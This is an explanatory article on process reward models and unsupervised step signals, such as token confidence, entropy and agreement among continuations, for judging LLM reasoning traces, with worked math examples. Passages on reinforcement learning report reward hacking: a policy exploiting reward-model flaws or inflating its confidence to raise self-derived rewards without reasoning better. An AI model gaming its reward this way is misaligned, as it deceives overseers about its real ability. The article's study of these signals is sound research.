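# Step-level confidence and agreement as unsupervised process reward signals

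## Why step feedback needs labels, and what might replace them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On hard problems, a model is often wrong if it answers immediately, but it is right much more often if it writes out its working first. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) reports that adding a phrase such as "Let us think step by step" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially, with no further training. Developers have since trained models to write long working by default. A *trace* is the text of one such attempt, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer. It consists of *steps*, which may be lines, paragraphs or any other unit that a researcher finds convenient.

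Anyone who wants to improve the model needs feedback on its traces. Feedback on the final answer alone goes by the name of *outcome supervision*, and feedback on every step is *process supervision*. An old schoolroom joke shows how they come apart. The problem is to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms, and the solution runs:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so the 6s cancel.
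3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is correct, but step 2 uses an invalid rule, which would also turn 15/54 into 1/4 instead of 5/18. Outcome supervision gives this trace full reward and so encourages the rule along with the answer, while process supervision marks step 2 as wrong.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One model learned almost entirely from final answers, and another learned from worked human solutions. They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 16.6% and 14.8% of the time. But when the final answer was right, the answer-trained model had made a reasoning error in 12.4% of cases, compared with 4.4% for the solution-trained model. These reasoning-error rates are uncertain because they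 average over raters who disagreed. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters have to see the mistake, and 22.8% if one is enough.

Solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps more often when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH, a harder set that includes competition problems. The share rose to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which both go up to olympiad level. Newer, stronger models may make such errors less often on the same problems. But the pattern held across all twelve models, which suggests that a right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning when a problem is near the limit of what a model can do.

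### Two sources of step labels

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a trace. It is usually a language model trained to output, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. This training needs labeled steps, which early work got from two sources.

People were the obvious source of step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labelers mark each step of solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labelers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Even these labels, the best-known of their kind, relied on known answers, because the labelers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their own misunderstandings. The labels also left room for a fair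 amount of disagreement, since labelers qualified for the job by matching the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a trial set.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labelers, but it still needs known answers. To label a step, it cuts the trace after that step. The text up to the cut is called a *prefix*, and a model writes several *continuations* from it, each ending in a final answer. A program compares those answers with the known one. Under the "hard" rule, the step's label is 1 if any continuation reaches the known answer and 0 if none does. Under the "soft" rule, the label is the fraction that reach it. If three of eight continuations reach it, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues ran eight continuations for every step of roughly 440,000 solutions.

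This measures whether the right answer is still within reach after a step, which is close to correctness but not the same. For example, in the 16/64 solution, nearly every continuation from step 2 would end at 1/4, so step 2 would get a top score. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems and found that the hard rule with four continuations matched their labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because extra attempts give more chances for a lucky recovery after a bad step.

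Many variants followed. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists tree searches that find the first error more efficiently, formal proof tools that label steps mechanically, and mixtures of human and automatic labels.

### Doing without people and without answers

The most obvious complaint about step labels is their cost. Ke and colleagues call step-by-step human annotation "prohibitively expensive to collect", and Wang and colleagues concede that their continuations need a lot of computing, even if they cost less than human annotation. Spending more doesn't help when nobody knows the final answer, because the continuation method has to count how many continuations reach it. Lightman and colleagues already expected that more complex domains would lack easy-to-check final answers.

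Some problems are also too hard for human checkers. In the ProcessBench project, the experts only had to find a mistake in someone else's solution, but they hesitated so much that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to work from. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, because no three out of five experts agreed on where the first error was, or whether there was one.

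One response is to give up on step feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded in training only for correct final answers and for following a formatting rule. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models because the model being trained tends to exploit them in large training runs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts two further reasons from the same project, which are that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and that their correctness is hard to judge. These are serious objections to step feedback, and checking only final answers may well be the better choice where known answers exist. But that approach doesn't help with problems that have no known answers, and it still gives the 16/64 trace full marks.

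The other response is to look for a substitute for the labels in the model's own output. Two signals need neither human annotators nor known answers. One is confidence, measured from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. The other is agreement among continuations of the same prefix. The most frequent answer can also serve as a *pseudo-label* in place of the known one. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM from token probabilities, with no step labels or known answers.

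There is early evidence that step feedback might be trustworthy even when nobody has checked the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained some reward models only on whether final answers were right, and the models' scores agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels used in training. The researchers warned that this might be a quirk of the dataset. The 16/64 trace discussed earlier is a reason for doubt, because its continuations would agree with one another almost perfectly, and a model can assign high probability to a bad rule.

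### How to tell whether a signal works

The baseline for most experiments is *majority voting*, also known as self-consistency, which samples N traces for one problem and returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no reward model or step scores. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) points out that it fails when the correct answer is not the most common one. In that case, taking more samples only makes the wrong result more certain.

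*Best-of-N* selection also samples N traces, but it scores each one and returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace, so a correct answer in the minority can still win. A PRM scores each step, so the step scores have to be combined into one score for the trace. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, and Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score. On 84 problems from American school competitions, with 100 traces per problem, the human-labelled PRM of Lightman and colleagues picked a correct answer 53.2% of the time, against 32.8% for majority voting. This is a large gain, but it measures only final answers, and a reward model can do well at best-of-N without identifying where a trace went wrong.

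ProcessBench tests that ability directly through *first-error localization*, in which a model must name the first wrong step in a trace or report that there is none. The task ends at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps count as correct. If a trace has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce wrong values. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed traces in which the model names the first wrong step and b is the share of flawless traces that it correctly passes. A model that passes every trace has a = 0% and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0%. A model with a = 30% and b = 90% has an F1 of 45%, compared with a plain average of 60%.

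By this measure, the Math-Shepherd reward model averaged 31.5 across the four problem sets, and a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is not clean, but it fits the suspicion that counting completions that reach the right answer by luck gives poor step labels on hard problems. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that was only prompted to find the error, reached 87.9. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on the same test for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important there. All ProcessBench scores also have a bias that can't be removed, because the benchmark leaves out solutions on which the experts disagreed.

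Many studies have no step labels and instead test whether the signal ranks good traces above bad ones, which is easier. *Within-problem AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a trace with a correct final answer above a trace with a wrong one, when both are attempts at the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The restriction to a single problem matters a great deal. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. A signal gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.2. The AUROC over all twenty traces is 0.90, but within each problem it is 0.5, because the signal only separates the easy problem from the hard one. Voting and best-of-N always compare attempts at the same problem, so the pooled figure doesn't measure how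 useful the signal is for them. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced a measure of this kind, called within-question discrimination, and Iwase and colleagues follow the same reasoning. "Correct" still refers to the final answer here, so the 16/64 trace counts as correct.

### How a reward changes the model

Voting and selection leave the model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes it, and the model under training is then called the *policy*. The version that matters here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy samples a group of traces: 64 in that work, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each trace receives a reward. If the reward comes from checking the final answer against a known correct one, it is a *verifiable reward*. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward and divides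 by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update then raises the probability of the tokens in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it in traces with a negative one. A cap on each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy prevent large, sudden changes to the policy. If four of sixteen traces earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so before the division the four have an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

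With outcome rewards, every token in a trace gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the cancelled 6s as much as the correct answer that follows them. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards. A PRM scores the end of each step, the algorithm normalizes those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A bad score on step 2 therefore lowers the advantages of tokens in steps 1 and 2, but not step 3.

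The value of that precision depends on how accurate the scores are. A PRM learns from imperfect labels and has systematic flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit these flaws during training, raising its reward without improving its reasoning, which is usually called *reward hacking*. A reward calculated from the policy's own probabilities has a further weakness, because each update changes those probabilities. Training can raise such a reward by making the model more confident, whether or not the model is right more often.

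## How step confidence and agreement are calculated

Researchers use "confidence" for three quantities. *Token probability* is how likely the next token is, *answer probability* is how likely a final answer is, and *stated confidence* is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups existing methods in much the same way. The three can differ widely for the same answer. For example, if a model works through 16/64, writes "so the answer is 1/4", and adds that it is 90% sure, its stated confidence is 90%, but its token probabilities and answer probability could be much higher or lower.

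Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that the last few tokens are a poor guide to a model's uncertainty, because earlier steps can settle the answer long before the model writes it. For example, if the earlier steps lead to 1/4, then once the model has written "the answer is 1/", the next token will be 4 with a probability close to 100%, even if one of those steps was wrong.

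The probability of the answer 1/4 is the chance that an attempt at the problem ends in 1/4, whatever reasoning it uses. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this from the probability of any single trace. Nobody can list every trace that ends in 1/4, so researchers sample some traces and calculate the fraction that do. If 14 of 20 sampled traces end in 1/4, the estimate is 0.7.

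A stated confidence, such as 90%, requires only text output, which is useful because most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) used three prompts to get this number: one for a single score, one for two candidate answers with a probability each, and one for a set of probabilities that sum to 1. P(True), a hybrid method that Iwase and colleagues used as a baseline, asks the model to rate its own answer and uses the probability of the token "True".

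Studies disagree about which kind of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the answer can depend on how the kinds are compared, even when the model's answers are the same. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number would take an extra prompt at every step, so the step-level methods below use token probabilities and sampled answers.

### Confidence at a single token

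At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then samples one. The table applies five measures to two toy distributions over three tokens, one where the model is nearly certain and one where all three tokens are plausible. Here p is a token's probability, V is the vocabulary size, and logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats.

| Measure | Formula | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
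|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sampled token | log p(sampled) | −0.02 or −4.61 | −0.92 or −1.20 |
| Token entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| Token confidence, k = 3 | −(1/k) Σ log p, over the top k tokens | 3.08 | 1.11 |
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V·p) | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Gap between the top two | p(first) − p(second) | 0.97 | 0.10 |

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare four of these measures and note that only the log-probability depends on which token the model drew. In the nearly certain distribution, the log-probability is usually −0.02, but one draw in fifty gives −4.61. Token entropy doesn't depend on the draw because it is the average of −log p over all the tokens the model might have drawn.

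Token confidence comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepConf, a method for filtering traces. A higher score means more confidence, although a negative mean log-probability usually measures uncertainty, because this mean covers the leading candidates, including those not chosen. When one token dominates, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, and their logarithms push the score up. In the example, the 0.98 token contributes only 0.02 to the sum and each 0.01 token contributes 4.61.

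*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) introduces self-certainty, which measures how far the whole distribution is from uniform. If k covers the entire vocabulary, token confidence equals self-certainty plus the constant log V, so the two rank positions identically. With a small k, the rankings can differ. A hundred equally likely tokens would have a token confidence of 4.61 at k = 3, which is higher than that of the nearly certain distribution. This probably matters little at realistic settings. DeepConf's released code requests the top 20 candidates, and even a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens would score only 11.9, below the default cutoff of 17.

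### Forking tokens

Most tokens in a trace are almost fully determined by the text before them. For *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, generated on AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. They call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because many are words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could take a new direction. Entropy is calculated at each position, so "since" may be a forking token in one sentence and not in the next.

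The 0.672 cutoff does not carry over to other settings because entropy depends on the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, the distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), and its entropy drops from 0.11 to 0.008.

Bigelow and colleagues had already used the term in a stricter sense. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. For example, when asked for the British head of state, a model that writes "the current year is 2021" goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, but if "2021" is replaced with "2024", it names King Charles. To find such tokens, the researchers substitute each likely alternative at each position in a response, sample a batch of completions, and compare the final answers. With two options per position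 and 30 completions for each, a 200-token response would require 12,000 completions.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a token is a fork in this stricter sense. If the three options in the (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) example were "so", "thus" and "hence", the entropy would be 1.09, but the choice would probably change nothing.

### From tokens to steps and traces

The total probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so it mostly reflects the trace's length. A trace of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Researchers therefore average the token scores. *Perplexity* is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-probability.

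The same average can be calculated for a single step. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) describes sampling several proposals for the next step and keeping the one with the highest average self-certainty. A score like this ranks steps, but it is not the probability that a step is correct. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) tried four ways of converting a step's mean log-probability to a number between 0 and 1. All four ranked the 300 test problems identically, and one of them gave every problem a score between 0.802 and 0.818.

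Another option is to look at how uncertainty changes between steps. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, define the entropy of step t, H(t), as the mean entropy of its tokens, and the change as

ΔH(t) = H(t−1) − H(t)

A positive value means the model was less uncertain than in the previous step. If four steps have entropies of 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, the changes are +0.05, −0.20 and +0.25. The last step scores best partly because the one before it was so uncertain, so the change is hard to interpret for any single step. Wei and colleagues found it close to useless for telling right steps from wrong ones. They prefer to replace each step's entropy with the highest value from that step onward and then average, which gives a late spike more weight than an early one. In the example, the four values become 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20, and the average rises from 0.30 to 0.39.

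Fu and colleagues object to averaging over a whole trace because many confident tokens can hide a local breakdown. They calculate *group confidence*, the mean token confidence over a sliding window of, say, the previous 2,048 tokens. A trace can then be scored in several ways:

- *Lowest group confidence* is the score of the weakest window.
- *Bottom 10% group confidence* is the mean of the weakest tenth of the windows.
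- *Tail confidence* is the mean token confidence over a fixed stretch at the end, such as the last 2,048 tokens.

If a 20,000-token trace has a token confidence of 12 across 2,048 tokens in the middle and 18 everywhere else, its mean confidence is 17.4, which would pass a cutoff of 17. The lowest window scores 12 and the bottom 10% of windows average about 13, so both measures fall well below the cutoff. Tail confidence is still 18 because it covers only the end of the trace.

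Averaging over a window can also hide a mistake. If the weak stretch were only 50 tokens long, the lowest window would score 17.9. The invalid cancellation in the 16/64 solution is shorter still, so a 2,048-token window gives little information about a single step of ordinary length. The minimum also tends to fall as traces get longer, because there are more windows that might score low.

Kang and colleagues defend the plain average. They argue that it still reflects an early error because the error lowers the model's confidence in the steps that follow. In their example, a quadratic equation, a wrong first step was followed by flawless algebra, and self-certainty stayed lower than in the correct solution, but one example is weak evidence. Still, the choice may not matter much for picking answers, since the best local measure beat the plain average by less than a percentage point in DeepConf's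 voting tests with the strictest filter.

All these scores take almost no extra computation, because the model produces the probabilities anyway, but getting access to those probabilities can be an obstacle. Entropy and self-certainty require the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, while token confidence requires only those of a few top candidates. A program can update group confidence as the model writes and stop a weak trace early, whereas an average over the whole trace is available only at the end.

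### Agreement among continuations

Agreement signals need extra samples instead of probabilities. Suppose a trace ends in the answer 10. A program cuts it after the third step, and the model writes eight continuations from that prefix. Five end in 12, two in 10 and one in 15. The estimated *answer distribution* at this prefix is 0.625 for 12, 0.25 for 10 and 0.125 for 15.

The simplest summary is the share of continuations that match the majority answer, which is 0.625. Another is the entropy of the answer distribution:

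−(0.625 log 0.625 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.125 log 0.125) = 0.90 nats

The entropy of the answers would be 0 if all eight continuations agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed. This is distinct from token entropy, because a model can have low token entropy throughout a step and still reach a different answer each time it continues from there.

The majority share in effect estimates Math-Shepherd's soft label by assuming that the majority answer is correct. If the correct answer is 12, the two are equal, but if it is 10, the soft label is 0.25.

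*Prefix consistency* checks whether particular answers come back. Iwase and colleagues pool the original answer with the answers from K continuations and score each candidate answer a as

c(a) = (number of answers in the pool equal to a) / (K + 1)

With the eight continuations above, the answer 10 scores 3/9 and the answer 12 scores 5/9. An answer that the original trace never reached can therefore score higher than the trace's own. In their main experiments, Iwase and colleagues cut each trace 75% of the way through and used a single continuation, so each candidate scores 0, 1/2 or 1.

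Zhao instead samples five continuations after every step and tracks how the distribution of their answers changes through the trace. One summary is the total drop in answer entropy from the first prefix to the last. Another is whether the trace is *monotone*, meaning that entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. This test is strict with only five samples, because a single differing answer can make a trace fail. If all five continuations agree after one step and four of five agree after the next, entropy rises from 0 to 0.50.

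The number of extra tokens needed to calculate agreement depends on how many cuts are made in the trace. One continuation from a 75% cut adds about a quarter as many tokens as the original trace. Eight continuations from each of the nine cuts in a trace with ten equal steps would add about 36 times as many. Zhao keeps the total to around 1,500 tokens per question by limiting each continuation to 150. Agreement also requires a visible trace that the model can continue, and Iwase and colleagues note that many commercial systems hide theirs. The answers must be comparable too, which is easy for numbers but difficult for computer programs, because two correct programs may look quite different.

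### Comparing steps across traces

A program can also compare the steps of different traces directly by turning the text of each step into a vector and calculating the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. But similar text does not always mean similar reasoning. For example, "So x = 2" and "so x = 3" are nearly identical as text, but one of them may be wrong.

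Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, compare partial traces by the answers they make likely. They sample several traces for a problem and collect the different final answers. For each prefix s and each answer y, they then define a distance:

d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ log p(next token of y, given s and the earlier tokens of y)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. A small distance means the model would give y a high probability if it had to answer at that point. *Consistency* is the share of prefixes that are closer to the trace's own answer than to any other. *Volatility* is the position of the last prefix that is closer to some other answer, counted from zero and divided by the number of prefixes. If a trace has five prefixes and its own answer is closest at the second, third and fifth, its consistency is 3/5. The last prefix closer to another answer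 is the fourth, at position 3, so the trace's volatility is also 3/5.

This method combines token probabilities with agreement. The model has to calculate the probability of every candidate answer at every prefix, but it doesn't have to write new continuations. High consistency and low volatility are supposed to indicate a correct trace. However, both measures compare a trace with its own answer, so a trace that favors the same wrong answer throughout gets a perfect score on both.

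## What theory says these signals can reveal

All of these measures come from the model's own probabilities, with no outside check on whether a step is correct. They can therefore reveal an error only if those probabilities differ between right and wrong steps. Some of their limits follow from the mathematics alone.

### Uncertainty about words and about answers

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as a series of states, where each state s is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Each state has a token entropy, H(next token | s), and an answer entropy, H(Y | s), where Y is the answer. Kim and colleagues measure progress by how much H(Y | s) falls. They argue that token entropy is a poor warning of errors because it only captures confidence about the next token.

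Choosing among synonyms such as "so", "thus" and "hence" can raise token entropy without affecting the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) avoids this problem for whole responses by sampling several, grouping those that mean the same thing, and calculating the entropy over the groups. If the sampled responses differed only in such words, they would form one group, with an entropy of 0.

Suppose a model reducing 15/54 writes that the 5s "cancel", giving that word a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative 0.02. Token entropy is only 0.10 nats. Nearly every continuation then ends in 1/4, so answer entropy is also close to 0, even though the correct answer is 5/18. Answer entropy therefore solves the synonym problem but does not detect a confident error like this one. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its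 own entropy measure, noting that low entropy can be "premature commitment to an incorrect path".

The two entropies are related. If Y is the answer the model will eventually give, then

average fall in H(Y | s) from the next token ≤ H(next token | s)

At "cancel", the next token can reduce uncertainty about the answer by at most 0.10 nats on average. Low token entropy therefore means that the choice of token can resolve little of that uncertainty, although the choice may still be wrong. High token entropy means only that the choice might resolve more. Because the limit applies to the average, the unlikely alternative could still lead to a completely different answer.

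Kim and colleagues plotted average token entropy over solutions to AIME 2024 problems by two Qwen models, and it fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. The average could still hide a brief rise at the step where a solution goes wrong. The paper uses "silent divergence" for reasoning that stays locally coherent while moving away from the correct answer. Using GPT-5 as a judge, the researchers found some form of collapse in 58% of wrong solutions from five models. But the categories of collapse include repetition and incoherence, which are not silent, so the figure doesn't show how common confident errors are.

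### What happens to step labels when the majority answer is wrong

Answer agreement avoids the synonym problem, but it requires a substitute for the known answer. Let v be the probability that a continuation from a given prefix reaches the correct answer. With a known answer, the expected value of Math-Shepherd's soft label is v. If we replace the known answer with m, the majority answer among complete traces for the problem, the expected label becomes the probability that a continuation reaches m.

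If m is correct, the expected label is still v. If m is wrong and only two answers are possible, every continuation that misses the correct answer reaches m, so the expected label is 1 − v. The table shows a trace in which step 2 helps and step 3 is a serious mistake.

| Expected label | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wrong majority answer, fixed for the problem | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
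| Majority answer chosen again at each prefix | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Scoring against a fixed wrong answer makes step 2 look like the mistake and step 3 like the recovery. Choosing the majority answer again at each prefix makes the score the larger of v and 1 − v, so all three steps seem to make progress.

The reversal is only partial when there are more than two possible answers. If 20% of continuations reach the correct answer, 50% reach m and 30% reach some other wrong answer, the label is 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it would be with two answers, because the last group correctly gets a reward of 0. *TR-ICRL* (2026) calls this a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, its majority answers were right only 16.56% of the time, but 71.71% of the resulting rewards were right. The second figure doesn't show much, because when most answers are wrong, a reward of 0 for everything would also be mostly right. A wrong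 majority answer also still gives every correct trace a reward of 0.

Sampling adds noise to all of these labels. The standard error of a label from n continuations is √(v(1 − v)/n), which is about 0.18 for v = 0.5 and n = 8. The difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.25, so a real drop from 0.6 to 0.4 after a bad step could easily go unnoticed. Reducing a single label's standard error to 0.05 would take 100 continuations. Choosing the majority again at each prefix also biases the label upward. With two equally likely answers and eight continuations, the majority share averages 0.64 instead of 0.5.

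The choice of m has its own sampling error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority answer. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sample may happen to favor a less likely one. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.55 and there is only one alternative, nine traces give the wrong majority 38% of the time and 101 traces about 16%. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.45, the same increase in traces raises the error rate from 62% to about 84%.

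Even when the correct answer is known, sampling more continuations doesn't fully correct the step labels derived from them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that these labels differ substantially from human step labels, whatever the sampling budget or the strength of the model.

### Why self-generated rewards sharpen a model

The majority answer can also serve as a training reward. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards traces that end in the majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze where such training leads. They start from a standard objective:

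average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty on it. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each trace's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.55 and another with 0.45. Traces with the majority answer receive a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and β is 0.5. The majority answer's weight is 0.55 × e² = 4.06, and the other answer's weight stays at 0.45. Dividing both by their sum, 4.51, gives probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. This result doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

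If the new policy then becomes the reference and the process repeats, the majority answer's probability rises to 0.985 and then to 0.998. If the penalty always refers to the original model instead, the optimum stays at 0.90. He and colleagues prove that, when the reference moves with the policy, the probability converges to 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same throughout training and each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the optimum. To check this, they trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 traces per update, and the majority answer's probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 updates.

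*PowerFlow* (2026) also derives this convergence for majority rewards, and *SIMIT* (2026) proves that when the majority is wrong, the correct answer's probability falls below its starting value. He and colleagues claim more broadly that all rewards based on a model's own outputs sharpen its distribution toward already likely outputs. For most rewards other than the majority reward, however, they give only a proof sketch, which omits self-certainty. Their general framework also does not cover rewards that compare continuations from a prefix.

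"What the model already favors" is also ambiguous. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that sharpening each next-token choice is different from sharpening whole solutions. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token B has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling gives B 69%, but doing the same to the four whole traces gives A 57%, because each trace through B has a probability of only 0.2. If the three B traces share an answer, a majority reward would favor that answer, while a reward for probable traces could favor A's.

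The majority reward does not favor sound reasoning among traces with the same answer. Suppose the 0.55 in the earlier example consists of 0.35 from sound traces and 0.20 from traces with an invalid step. After the update, these shares become 0.57 and 0.33, so their ratio is unchanged.

Sharpening does help when the majority answer is right but the model often misses it on a single attempt. Suppose the majority is right on 70% of problems, and every problem has the 0.55 and 0.45 split. Single attempts are right 52% of the time at first, and full sharpening raises this to 70%. That equals the accuracy of majority voting before training, which on this account is the highest accuracy sharpening can reach.

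### Why wrong rewards may cancel out

Training can exceed that ceiling in practice. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that TTRL raised the accuracy of 64-trace voting from 66.4% to 85.2% for one model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. They argue that the usual theory is wrong to treat each problem separately. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, and at practical batch sizes, a problem's own traces account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The rest comes from other problems, so a wrong reward does little harm unless many wrong rewards push the model in the same direction.

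Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε. Its expected value becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ε and leaves the correct advantage multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large but points in the same direction (before any division by the standard deviation).

Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the update from each reward and the update from known answers, correcting for sampling noise. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, randomly flipping 20% of the rewards left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by length, choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, cut it to 0.29. Majority rewards gave a cosine of 0.997, so their errors mostly canceled out. Weighting the vote by self-certainty lowered it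 to 0.975, because the weighting favors confident answers on every problem.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a wrong majority must make the model worse on that problem, but it doesn't make majority rewards equivalent to rewards based on known answers. In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, 64-trace voting accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with known answers. The experiments rewarded only final answers. Step rewards might do worse if they favored the same style of step everywhere, such as routine algebra that a model writes with high confidence.

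### What a step signal would have to add

To beat majority voting, a step signal must distinguish between traces that the vote counts equally. Among traces that simplify 16/64 to 1/4, for example, those that divide both numbers by 16 should score higher than those that cancel the 6s. When the majority is wrong, traces with the correct answer must score high enough to make up for being fewer. If 55% of traces give the wrong answer and 45% give the correct one, a score-weighted vote picks the correct answer only if its traces' average score is more than 1.22 times that of the others.

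*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority reward can't contain more information about correctness than the samples it is computed from. This is true of any summary of the samples, and it doesn't show that the discarded information is useful. *CoRE* (2026) tries to use some of that information by scoring each group of matching answers on its size and on the coherence and confidence of its traces, so a smaller group can be chosen over a larger one.

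Agreement among continuations has a less obvious limit. With only two answers, the less common one can never have the higher return rate, meaning the share of its traces that end in it again after being cut and continued. Suppose 55 of 100 traces end in a wrong answer A and 45 in the correct answer B. If the same model continues each trace once from the same token position, the results are new draws from the same distribution, so on average 55 will again end in A and 45 in B. As many traces must therefore switch from A to B as from B to A. If nine switch each way, 46 of the 55 A traces return to A (84%) and 36 of the 45 B traces return to B (80%).

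A third answer removes this limit. Suppose a wrong answer, A, has 40 traces, the correct answer, B, has 35, and another wrong answer, C, has 25. If 15 traces switch each way between A and C, and two switch each way between A and B and between B and C, then traces that gave A return to it 58% of the time, while traces that gave B return to it 89% of the time. Prefix consistency can therefore favor a correct minority answer when wrong traces are spread among several answers. Cutting at 75% of the trace may also help, because the position of the cut then depends on the trace's full length.

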